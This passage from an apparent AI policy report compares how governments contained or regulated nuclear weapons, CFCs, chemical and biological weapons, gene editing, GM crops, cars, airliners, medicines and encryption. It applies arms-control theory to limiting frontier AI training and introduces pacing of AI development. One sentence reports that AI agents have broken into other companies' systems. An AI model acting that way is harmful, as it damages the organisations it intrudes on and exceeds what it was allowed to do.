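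Iraq belonged to the treaty from its early days but ran a secret weapons programme. Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, explains how inspectors missed it. Before the 1991 Gulf War, they visited the Tuwaitha research centre twice a year but saw only the facilities Iraq had declared, which took up little more than a quarter of the site.

After Iraq lost the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave the inspectors much wider powers. At a site where Iraq claimed to make electrical transformers, they noticed a power supply far too large for that work. A similar clue might expose a hidden data centre. Guards later refused the inspectors entry to a military camp. Two of them climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back, and two others chased it by car and found nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with uranium enrichment equipment. Iraq then admitted to having almost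 400 tonnes of unreported uranium. It had also secretly produced six grams of plutonium, and IAEA records from 1991 show that the agency was particularly concerned that a facility under inspection was involved.

The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors more information and access. But *Additional Protocol Adopted*, from the German political foundation KAS, describes it as voluntary. Kelley adds that the agency has effectively forfeited its long-standing right to demand "special inspections" by using it only twice in about fifty years. Inspection later worked very well in Iraq, where by 2003 the agency had thoroughly documented that no nuclear programme remained, but the United States and its allies still invaded.

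#### North Korea's withdrawal

The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* records that inspections in North Korea began in 1992 and soon showed a mismatch between the plutonium the country had declared and the waste from producing it. This suggested that North Korea had more plutonium than it admitted. It refused access to two suspect sites, and in 1993 the agency's board reported it to the Security Council.

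A 1994 deal with the United States froze North Korea's known reactors. When the deal collapsed in 2002, North Korea cut the International Atomic Energy Agency's seals, disabled its cameras and expelled its inspectors. It announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. SIPRI estimates that it now has about 60 warheads. The inspectors were competent and had access, but no government was willing to do what was needed to stop North Korea.

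CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* observes that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. This is true of North Korea only because it left the treaty before producing them. If the inspectors' analysis was right, North Korea had separated undeclared plutonium while still a member.

#### Iran since the bombing

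Military strikes can destroy a nuclear plant but can also end inspections. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, the war that began in February 2026 hit nuclear facilities again. Iran has not let inspectors return to the sites bombed in 2025. One of its declared enrichment plants was due for its first inspection on the day the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the IAEA's admission in November that it doesn't know the plant's exact location or whether it holds nuclear material. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" a few days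 later.

#### Why the limit has mostly held

The limit on nuclear weapons is weak containment that has lasted for more than half a century. A major reason is that weapons programmes leave physical traces, as Koonin stresses, but most governments also gave up little by accepting the limit. They could still build power stations, and allies under American protection had less need of a bomb. The treaty could allow power stations while restricting weapons because the two are separate things, whereas the same AI model may both repair software and attack it.

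The bargain behind the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is under strain. SIPRI reports that in May 2026 the treaty's review conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals had expired in February.

### What AI researchers take from the nuclear case

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. The works differ on secrecy, among other things. In the late 1930s the physicist Leó Szilárd urged colleagues to keep research on nuclear fission secret. Grace finds that Szilárd had limited or ambiguous success at best. Toby Ord notes that Soviet spies worked inside the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme. He concludes that even a laboratory guarded that closely would leak its main ideas, so an AI developer shouldn't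 delay safety work in the hope of a long, secure lead at the end. Zaidi and Dafoe object to secrecy itself because they think it can harm an organisation's decisions and the trust that cooperation requires.

Researchers agree more about the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed to put all dangerous nuclear work under an international body. Boudreaux and colleagues think that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and that rivals would reject an AI agreement for the same reason if it preserved one country's lead. They also think the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both benefited from denying other countries nuclear weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe draw a more hopeful lesson, that a shock like Hiroshima can briefly make radical proposals politically possible.

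The largest dispute is over an "IAEA for AI". Critics say that software is harder to monitor than uranium, that private companies lead its development, that governments don't agree on the danger as they did after 1945, and that the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules. Mauricio Baker replied in 2023 that verifying an AI treaty could become about as manageable as verifying nuclear ones if inspectors concentrated on chips and governments prepared the methods in advance. Anthropic's disclosure has since weakened that case, because inspectors would have to find smaller clusters of chips. Sastry and colleagues, who favour controls on computing power, had already noted that the comparison with uranium is limited because chips aren't radioactive and publishing a model's weights has no nuclear equivalent.

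Hatz argues that comparing AI with nuclear technology is useful even where the two differ, because the comparison can show that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. This is a reasonable defence of the research, but it gives less support to the claim that the nuclear treaty proves an AI treaty would work.

### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, safe to handle and widely used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985.

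In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol. It first required members to halve their production of the main CFCs, and later amendments ended production almost entirely, by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in developing ones. A fund paid for by rich countries covers much of the cost of switching in poorer ones. Members may not trade CFCs with countries outside the agreement, which gave countries that wanted to keep buying or selling them a strong reason to join. Every member of the United Nations has joined.

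Countries have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals that the Montreal Protocol controls. A UN scientific assessment in 2022 projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

#### Illegal production of CFC-11

In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues used air measurements from remote stations to show that emissions of one of these chemicals, CFC-11, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or roughly a quarter, since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. The following year Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40% to 60% of the increase to eastern China. Investigators from a campaign group had meanwhile found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper.

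China's government then cracked down. Global emissions fell from an average of about 69,000 tonnes a year in 2014–2017 to 52,000 in 2019, close to the level before the increase. Most of the remaining emissions leak from old foam and equipment.

The CFC phase-out comes closest to strong containment among the cases here, although the illegal factories kept it from being complete. Chemists still know how to make CFCs, but hardly anyone has a reason to. A few large companies, led by DuPont, made much of the supply and could profit from selling substitutes. Not all of those substitutes were ready in 1987, but the prospect of a phase-out gave companies a reason to develop them. Some turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, which governments agreed in 2016 to phase down.

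Detection was unusually easy because a leak anywhere in the world mixes into air that scientists can sample. Scientists still took about five years to notice the violation and longer to find its source. Secretly training an AI model would leave no comparable trace in the air.

### Chemical weapons

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons in war but let countries keep them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also bans possessing them. Members must declare their stocks and destroy them while inspectors watch, and plants that handle certain chemicals must accept regular visits. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite this system as one model for their plan to control AI chips.

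Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. The United States destroyed the last of these in July 2023, eleven years after the extended deadline, and the treaty's inspectors confirmed it that month.

Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention can confirm the destruction only of what a country declares. Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons. International investigators later found that its air force had used sarin in 2017 and chlorine in 2018. Russia announced in 2017 that it had destroyed its whole stock. The British government says Russian intelligence officers used a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury the next year.

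The convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory. In its first 25 years no government used this power, perhaps because an inspection that found nothing would have embarrassed the country that asked for it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has achieved weak containment. This was easier to achieve because protective suits and masks make gas much less useful against well-equipped armies, and because large stocks are bulky and dangerous to store. Chemical companies also supported the convention, since it left their ordinary business alone. Chlorine remains a gap because water companies need it, so no government can ban it.

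### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped draft it, then expanded its programme, hiding much of the work in a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme, which prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons.

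In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military facility in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but couldn't prove it. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992. Matthew Meselson and colleagues later mapped where the victims had been on the day of the leak and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind.

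The Biological Weapons Convention completely failed to restrain the Soviet Union for at least fifteen years. The lack of inspections may even have encouraged the Soviet programme, because neither side had a way to reassure the other. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, but some Soviet scientists later recalled assuming that the Americans were cheating too.

Negotiators spent years on a system of inspections for biological weapons, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001. It argued that inspectors would probably miss real violations while exposing the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. AI companies could make the same objection. Koonin lists some outward signs of a biological programme, such as large animal trials or a campaign to vaccinate a country's own population, but considers them imperfect.

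Nobody knows how many countries have biological weapons today, so containment has been weak at best. Armies have rarely used them, but the weapons' drawbacks may explain this as much as the treaty banning them does. Disease acts slowly and can infect the attacker's own people.

### Useful technologies that societies held back

Koonin claims that governments can't keep restraining a technology that benefits large numbers of people. Testing this requires cases where the restraint deprived people of something useful, so anthrax bombs and leaking refrigerators, which few people miss, are poor tests.

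#### Heritable gene editing

Doctors already edit the genes of patients with sickle-cell disease. Heritable editing changes an embryo's genes, so the person it becomes can pass the change on to their children. It could prevent some inherited diseases, but a mistake would also pass to later generations.

Most countries with a relevant policy forbid heritable human genome editing. Françoise Baylis and colleagues surveyed 106 countries in 2020 and found that 75 prohibited it, five of them with exceptions, and that none explicitly permitted it. The United States has no direct ban, but since 2015 Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering any application for a trial.

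The Chinese scientist He Jiankui broke the rule in 2018, when he announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child followed, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. The authorities hadn't discovered the experiment beforehand. The public learned of it from a journalist and from He himself, and a more discreet scientist might have escaped notice.

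As of the end of 2025, nobody had publicly documented another case, so containment has been nearly strong, though over a short period. It helps that editing an embryo requires a fertility clinic, which in many countries needs a licence. Most couples at risk of passing on a disease can also have a clinic test their embryos and choose a healthy one, so they lose little from the ban. Demand may grow, as several American start-ups announced plans in 2025 to develop the technology.

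#### Genetically modified crops in the European Union

Farmers worldwide plant more than 200 million hectares of genetically modified crops, mostly to resist insects or tolerate weedkiller. In the EU they plant about 50,000 hectares, almost all in Spain and Portugal, and the only crop approved for cultivation is one variety of maize. EU law requires a safety assessment and approval for each crop. EU governments granted no new approvals between 1998 and 2004. Since 2015 they have been able to ban cultivation on their own territory even if the EU approves a crop, and more than half did so almost immediately.

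Compliance with EU restrictions on genetically modified crops has been good. Romania was growing over 100,000 hectares of modified soybeans in 2006 and stopped when it joined the EU the following year, although the crop had been profitable for its farmers. The main violations have been accidental, as when traces of an unapproved American rice turned up in European shops in 2006. Compliance is easy to check because a field is hard to hide and a cheap laboratory test can identify the crop.

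Cultivation of genetically modified crops is strongly contained in many member states but weakly contained in the EU as a whole. The technology itself was never contained, since European farmers feed their animals around 30 million tonnes of imported soy products a year, most of them from modified plants, and much of the research moved to other continents. Shoppers noticed little loss because the food on sale was no more expensive and no worse, and many of them distrusted modified food.

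The EU has restricted genetically modified crops for more than 25 years, against the wishes of large companies and the governments of the United States, Canada and Argentina. Those three countries won a trade case over the approval delays in 2006. The restrictions may now be loosening. In December 2025 EU negotiators provisionally agreed to treat many gene-edited plants much like conventional ones.

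#### Nuclear power in the United States

American utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, then ordered no more for about thirty years. The country still has about 94 reactors, which supply just under a fifth of its electricity. The limit on building was unintended, and came partly from the time and money it took to satisfy safety regulators.

People disagree about how much regulation contributed to the decline of nuclear plant construction in the United States. Those who blame regulation point out that safety rules kept changing while plants were being built, especially after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, so builders had to redo finished work. But orders for new plants had already collapsed five years before the accident, which weakens this explanation. Growth in electricity demand had slowed sharply after the 1973 oil crisis, and high interest rates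 made a plant that took ten years to build extremely expensive.

In 2020, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues examined five decades of American reactor construction costs. They attributed more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" factors such as supervising workers, and found that safety rules explained only part of the later rise in the cost of the concrete shells around reactors. But some of the extra supervision may have been a response to the rules. Jessica Lovering and colleagues found in 2016 that costs fell over time in South Korea, which also regulates its reactors. This suggests that the design of the rules, and building the same reactor repeatedly, matter more than whether a country regulates at all.

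The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia opened in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and cost more than double the original estimate. In 2025 President Trump ordered the nuclear regulator to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months.

This is at most weak containment by regulation, and it was largely unintended. It still counts against Koonin's claim, since Americans went without a useful technology for decades and few voters demanded it back. The restraint also did serious harm, because utilities burned coal and gas instead, and pollution from coal has killed many more Americans than the country's nuclear power stations have.

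### Successes that nobody tested

A limit may look successful simply because few people want what it forbids. Demand differs greatly across the seven cases.

| Technology | Containment | Demand for it |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Weak, for over fifty years | Intense in a few states, absent in most |
| CFCs | Nearly strong | Very wide until substitutes arrived |
| Chemical weapons | Weak | Low among well-equipped armies |
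| Biological weapons | Weak at best; failed against the Soviet Union | Low in most states, as far as anyone knows |
| Heritable gene editing | Nearly strong so far | Low, perhaps rising |
| Modified crops in the EU | Strong in many member states, weak across the EU | Some farmers, few shoppers |
| Nuclear power in the US | Weak, and largely unintended | High until costs rose and demand for electricity slowed |

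Bleek's figures show that the apparent success of limits on nuclear weapons depends on which countries are counted. Ten countries have built the weapons, which is about 5% of the world's countries, 32% of those that explored the idea and around 60% of those that launched a programme. The 5% figure makes the Non-Proliferation Treaty look more effective than it was, because it includes countries such as Iceland that never explored building weapons. But six of the ten had their weapons before the treaty opened for signature in 1968, so the 60% figure understates its effect. Of the other ten or eleven programmes, four succeeded.

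Research on sanctions points to another flaw in counting only the countries that tried to get nuclear weapons. A government that expects sanctions may never start a programme, so the count misses cases where the policy succeeded. Contributors to a review forum run by ISSF, a network of security scholars, take this to imply that without American pressure there would be far more than nine nuclear powers today.

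Cases where demand for a technology was low are poor guides to AI, because the United States, China and the largest technology companies are already spending heavily to build more capable models. They are in the position of states that had already launched a nuclear programme, which sanctions generally failed to stop.

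## Technologies that spread under regulation, and what explains the difference

Governments have let most useful technologies spread, including cars, airliners and medicines, and made rules to reduce the harm. By contrast, the United States spent years trying to keep strong encryption software from the rest of the world, then gave up.

### Cars

In 1923 about 19 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. By 2024 the rate was about 1.2, although traffic had grown nearly fortyfold. At the 1923 rate, crashes would have killed about 600,000 Americans in 2024 instead of about 39,000.

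Federal safety standards explain only part of the decline. Congress authorised them in 1966, when the rate had already fallen to about 5.5. Better roads, traffic signals, driving tests and more practised drivers probably explain much of the early improvement, and state and city governments contributed to some of these changes.

The later rules changed both cars and drivers' behavior. From 1968 manufacturers had to fit seat belts in new cars, but in the early 1980s only about one driver in seven wore one. New York passed the first state law requiring people to wear them in 1984, other states followed, and about nine in ten people in front seats now do. The federal road safety agency estimated in 2015 that vehicle safety technology had saved about 613,000 lives since 1960, more than half of them through seat belts. That figure includes lives saved by equipment that manufacturers introduced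 before they had to.

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that people in safer cars drove more recklessly, which cancelled out the benefit. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav later tested this on seat-belt laws and found no significant evidence of more reckless driving.

Car safety rules in the United States did not limit how many people could own a car or how far they could drive, and Americans now have more than 280 million vehicles. Regulators could also wait to learn from crashes, because each one killed only a few people and manufacturers could improve the next year's models. Learning from accidents would work much better for AI that makes mistakes in hiring than for AI able to design a pathogen.

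### Aviation

Aviation regulators certify each new type of aircraft, license pilots, and oversee factories and maintenance. After a crash, investigators look for the cause rather than someone to punish, and the regulator can order every airline to fix the same fault.

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated that the worldwide risk of dying on a commercial flight fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Annual passenger numbers grew from about 310 million in 1970 to more than 4.5 billion. Better engines and navigation also made flying safer, so it is hard to say how much of the fall in risk was due to regulation.

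The Boeing 737 MAX shows how certification can fail. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' own employees do much of the checking on its behalf. Its acting head told Congress in 2019 that taking all of this work back would require about 10,000 more staff. Boeing had added software to the MAX that pushed the nose down when a sensor showed the nose was too high. Late in development, Boeing made this software much more powerful, but key FAA officials didn't know. The software relied on a single sensor, and false readings led to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people.

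Congressional investigators blamed Boeing for withholding information and the FAA for weak oversight. The FAA had the power to refuse to certify the aircraft but relied on Boeing for much of its information about it. An AI regulator modelled on the FAA, as Amodei proposes, could easily end up relying on AI developers in the same way.

Regulators could at least reverse their mistake in approving the Boeing 737 MAX. Within days of the second crash they had grounded all 387 aircraft in service, and the FAA kept them grounded for 20 months. Regulators could do this because every airliner has a registered owner and needs an airport. A hosted AI model would be about as easy to withdraw.

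### Medicines

Since 1938, American drug makers have had to show that a medicine is safe before selling it. The year before, a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent had killed more than 100 people. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence. The drug caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children worldwide, but only about 17 of the known cases were in the United States. Those cases occurred partly because the manufacturer had given samples to more than a thousand doctors while it waited for approval. Requiring approval only before release would leave a similar gap for AI, because companies use models internally before releasing them.

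In 1962 Congress also required companies to prove that their drugs worked. A review of 3,443 older products found that 1,051, about 30%, did not work. Patients had been paying for these for years, so the requirement had a large benefit that is easy to overlook.

People also die when approval delays a good drug. In the 1970s the physician William Wardell found that British patients had received some valuable medicines years before Americans, and called this the "drug lag". Officials have a reason to be slow, since the public can see the people harmed by a bad drug but rarely those who died waiting for a good one.

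Hiring more staff sped up reviews considerably. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers, and the typical review time fell from more than two years to about one. The process can move much faster in an emergency. The FDA authorised the first COVID-19 vaccine 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome.

The FDA has more control over which drugs companies sell than over how people use them. Doctors may prescribe an approved drug for an unapproved purpose, and a study of American prescriptions from 2001 found that they did so about a fifth of the time. The FDA can also miss a danger when it approves a drug. The painkiller Vioxx was on the market for five years before Merck withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks.

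### US export controls on encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of bits, each a 0 or a 1, and every extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A computer that could try every 40-bit key in an hour would need about seven and a half years to try every 56-bit key, and far longer than the age of the universe to try every 128-bit key.

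Until late 1996 the United States treated nearly all encryption as a weapon, and exporters needed a licence from the State Department. The department generally allowed exports of commercial products with 40-bit keys, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, a 2001 briefing for American legislators. Americans could use any encryption at home. The government wanted to keep reading foreign messages, and *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) describes the controls as a way to delay the spread of strong encryption abroad, an aim this report calls weak containment.

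#### How it spread anyway

Phil Zimmermann wrote PGP, a free program that gave ordinary people strong encryption. It reached foreign users even though people had uploaded it only to sites in the United States, and the Justice Department investigated him for three years. In 1994 an engineer, Phil Karn, asked permission to export a textbook on cryptography and a disk with the same text. The State Department allowed the book to be exported freely but placed the disk under arms controls, even though a foreign reader could type in the code from the book.

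Foreign companies also wrote their own encryption products. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) found 805 from 35 countries outside the United States, 22% more than 18 months earlier. At least 167 used strong encryption, and on average the foreign products were comparable in quality to American ones. One German company, Brokat, won half of Europe's internet banking market by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in American browsers.

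Americans for Computer Privacy, a group that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of this survey. A count of products also doesn't show how many people used them. Hoffman and colleagues themselves cite a 1996 government study that found American software still dominated world markets and that some foreign products might be less secure than advertised.

In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) concludes that the controls very probably limited the spread of strong encryption, but that motivated users still got it and may have been the people the intelligence agencies worried about most. The delay would have been worth little if it mainly affected people who posed no threat.

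#### The relaxation

The US government loosened its controls on encryption exports in stages. In late 1996 it moved oversight of commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department and allowed 56-bit exports if the company promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover keys. It dropped that condition in 1998. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), published on 14 January, put the largest change into effect. After a technical review, companies could sell retail products with keys of any length everywhere except in seven countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism.

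It isn't clear which pressure on the encryption export rules mattered most. Online banks and shops needed strong encryption, and software companies lobbied hard. One think tank projected losses of $35 billion to $95 billion over five years, an estimate nobody could check. In May 1999 a federal appeals court found that the rules violated the right to free speech, since programmers communicate through code, but other courts disagreed.

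The controls did some lasting damage. Engineers had built the weak "export-grade" option into common standards, and it was still causing security flaws in 2015. Kehl and colleagues add that many companies couldn't afford to make two versions of a product, so Americans often got the weak one too.

Vermeer therefore warns against any AI policy that depends heavily on controlling software or model weights. The warning fits open-weight models very well but closed ones less well, because Zimmermann wanted to give his program away, whereas a company that has spent large sums on training wants to keep its weights secret. Building a frontier model also takes thousands of chips, while a few good programmers could write encryption software from published mathematics.

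### Why some arms control works

In 2023, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe published a theory of why countries agree to limit some military technologies and not others. Almost all of these technologies also have civilian uses, so a treaty has to restrict the military use while allowing the civilian one. It has to allow enough inspection to catch cheating, but inspectors may also learn secrets that would help an enemy. Vaynman and Volpe argue that two properties of a technology determine how severe this trade-off is.

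Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. A battleship has heavy guns and armour that a cargo ship lacks, but a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. Inspectors need more access when the two uses are harder to tell apart.

Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use a technology. Inspectors in a nuclear plant learn little about the rest of a country's military, but inspectors in a drone factory might learn how the country makes many of its other weapons and commercial products. The government therefore has much more to lose by letting inspectors into the drone factory.

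| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Good prospects: long-range missiles since 1970 | Some prospects, with little or no inspection: warships |
| Hard to tell apart | Some prospects, with close inspection: nuclear technology | A "dead zone": cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970 |

Vaynman and Volpe tested this on 24 technologies, some of which changed category over time. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze. Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans demanded inspections, which the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s most missiles were in underground silos and looked quite different from space rockets. The two countries could then agree on limits and check them by satellite.

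As satellites took on more military and commercial tasks, it became harder to tell a repair craft from a weapon, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. The Soviets worried that even the Space Shuttle could attack their satellites.

The change in missiles and satellites is good evidence, because the same two governments were negotiating in both cases. But relations between them also worsened in the late 1970s, and Vaynman and Volpe classified the cases themselves. Only five cases fall in the dead zone, and one of them, biotechnology, does have a treaty, though without inspectors.

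### Other explanations

A theory of arms control agreements can't explain why Europe grows so few genetically modified crops or why Americans own so many cars. Outside arms control, the closest equivalent of distinguishability is how easily an inspector can recognise what a rule forbids. Several other factors may also affect how far a regulated technology spreads.

Limits on a technology are easier to enforce when there is a chokepoint, and easier to accept when there is a substitute. Visible harm leads the public to demand action, but those who would lose from a limit have a reason to resist it.

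A company has more incentive to break a limit when more companies share the harm. Suppose that breaking the limit earns a company 10 and does 50 of harm, shared equally among all the companies. With four companies, the one that cheats suffers 12.5 of the harm, which is more than it gains. With ten, it suffers only 5, so it gains by cheating. This assumes that the gain and the total harm stay the same as the number of companies grows. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, traces the idea to the economist Thomas Schelling.

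| Technology and outcome | Violation easy to recognise? | Deeply built in? | Chokepoint | Substitute | Producers | Visible harm? | Who pays for a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: limited | No | No | Uranium, plutonium | An ally's protection | Few | Yes | A few states |
| CFCs: nearly ended | Mostly | Yes | Chemical plants | Other chemicals | Few | Partly | Manufacturers, at first |
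| Biological weapons: barely limited | No | Civilian side only | None | Other weapons | Many | Rarely | A few states |
| Heritable gene editing: limited | Partly | No | Fertility clinics | Embryo testing | Many | Little so far | A few couples |
| Modified crops in the EU: limited | Yes | No | Seed approval | Ordinary crops | Few | No | Some farmers |
| Strong encryption: slowed, then released | No | Increasingly | None | None | Many | Rarely | Software companies, their customers |
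| Cars: spread | Yes | Yes | Factories | Few | Few | Yes | Almost everyone |
| Airliners: spread | Yes | Yes | Factories, airports | Few | Few | Yes | Travellers |
| Medicines: spread | Mostly | Yes | Factories, pharmacies | Varies | Many | Yes | Patients |

Governments kept the tightest limits where few people lost much by them, usually because a substitute existed. Even a widely used technology can be contained if people can switch to something else, as they did with the CFCs that were in refrigerators everywhere. But limits can fail even when people lose little by them. Most countries lost little by giving up biological weapons, but the Soviet Union could cheat for years because no chokepoint existed and violations were hard to recognise.

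Cars and airliners had chokepoints too, but governments used them to enforce safety rules and never tried to cap the numbers. A chokepoint therefore makes it possible to limit a technology but doesn't give governments a reason to do so. Visible harm seems to lead to regulation more than to containment. Crashes and poisonings led to safety laws, while the EU restricted genetically modified crops without any visible victims.

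Nine well-known cases can't establish why regulation contained some technologies and not others. The labels are rough, and several of the factors tend to occur together. Almost all of them worked against containing encryption, so the failure to contain it can't show which one was decisive.

### Where AI fits

AI's position depends on whether a government wants to limit the training of frontier models or their everyday use.

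| Factor | Frontier training | Everyday use |
|---|---|---|
| Violation easy to recognise? | Partly: large sites are visible, their work isn't | No |
| Deeply built in? | Less so: it happens at few sites | Yes, and increasingly |
| Chokepoint | Advanced chips, though training needs fewer of them each year | The developer's servers, or nothing for downloaded models |
| Substitute | Existing models | Older software and human work |
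| Who has to comply | Perhaps five to twelve companies | More than a billion people |
| Visible harm? | Mostly predicted | Some, but scattered |
| Who pays for a limit | AI companies and investors first, others later | Users, at once |

Everyday use of AI resembles the use of cars, but downloaded models are also as hard to recall as PGP was. Frontier training is closer to the cases that governments managed to limit, though several of the entries for it are open to dispute.

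#### Telling uses apart

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone because they think military and civilian systems will look alike from outside, and governments won't let rivals examine software that runs throughout their armies and economies. Hatz describes related research by Jeffrey Ding, who found that countries needed a high degree of trust even to share complex nuclear safety technology, because sharing it could expose sensitive information.

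*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024), written at OpenAI, applies the theory to each stage of a model's development. Military and civilian work are hard to tell apart at every stage. A government could, for example, adapt a customer-service model for intelligence analysis. But Hickey considers computing power the most promising input to monitor, and thinks integration matters most once a model is in use. That makes training a better stage for an agreement than deployment.

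A limit on all large training runs would avoid part of the problem, because inspectors would only need to know how much computing went into a model, not whether it was for hospitals or drones. Vaynman and Volpe's evidence is little help in judging such a rule, since they left out components such as microprocessors. Classifying the work and protecting companies' methods would still be difficult.

New hardware might help with this. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests devices that could block civilian chips from training on dangerous biological data, so that such work could happen only in controlled facilities. A device that reported only whether its owner had followed the rule would reveal few secrets. The paper also suggests that a chip might detect that it was being used to fly a military drone and lock itself, though it describes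 this idea as more speculative.

A ban on dangerous capabilities would be harder to verify than a limit on computing power. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that other experts can check. No comparable method can show in advance that an AI system will cause harm.

#### Chips, harm and incentives

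Suleyman told Axios that people can keep control of AI because it is "grounded in chips" and runs on physical cables. Vermeer thinks that nuclear-style governance could suit AI that is very dangerous, needs substantial resources and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor. Makrehchi thinks AI stays bounded only while computing power, energy and data remain scarce. Anthropic's disclosure about its training compute suggests that computing power is already a weaker chokepoint than many people assumed.

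In 2024 Vermeer wrote that catastrophic AI scenarios were less detailed than those for nuclear war, and that the public might never fear AI in the same way. Since then, AI agents have broken into other companies' systems, and most Americans have come to think that AI is developing too fast. But these incidents did far less harm than the bombing of Hiroshima, and people may respond by demanding safer products rather than less AI training.

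Dasdan is the most pessimistic about incentives. In a preliminary paper, he compares AI with successful arms control on eight dimensions and finds conditions less favourable for AI on most of them. He also ranks AI as worse than climate change or nuclear weapons in how strongly individual incentives work against cooperation. A computer has checked the theorems and arithmetic, but the scores behind the ranking are Dasdan's own judgments.

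His theory also allows for lasting cooperation when the same parties deal with each other repeatedly, notice cheating and punish it heavily enough. A dozen frontier developers might meet these conditions if inspectors could see what they were doing, but a billion users could never meet them.

#### Moving AI out of the dead zone

Neither column of the table is fixed. Open-weight releases and cheaper training both make the first column look more like the second.

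Missiles became easier to limit once they were in silos, away from space launch sites. A government could deliberately separate AI work in a similar way, by allowing the largest training runs only in licensed data centres that served no customers and did no military work. Inspectors could then check the training runs without seeing much other work. Companies would object to the cost, because they could no longer move chips between training and serving customers as demand changed. A country with a secret military project would keep it somewhere else.

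## Slowing development without stopping it

Inspectors at licensed data centres could see how much frontier training was under way, but governments would still have to decide how much to allow. Pacing means deliberately slowing the development of more capable models without stopping it. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define it as controlling when AI systems above a given level of capability appear, either in one country or worldwide.

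Pacing goes further than regulating conduct, which lets a developer move as fast as it likes if it tests every model and publishes every result. Pacing is weak rather than strong containment, because governments that adopt it expect developers to build the delayed capability eventually. It begins before anyone has the capability, whereas Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview only after building it.

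In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, comparing AI development to a car. A pause means braking, while pacing means not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour, at least until somebody can turn the engine off. The rocket engine stands for recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to develop better AI models.

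### From a six-month pause to a speed limit

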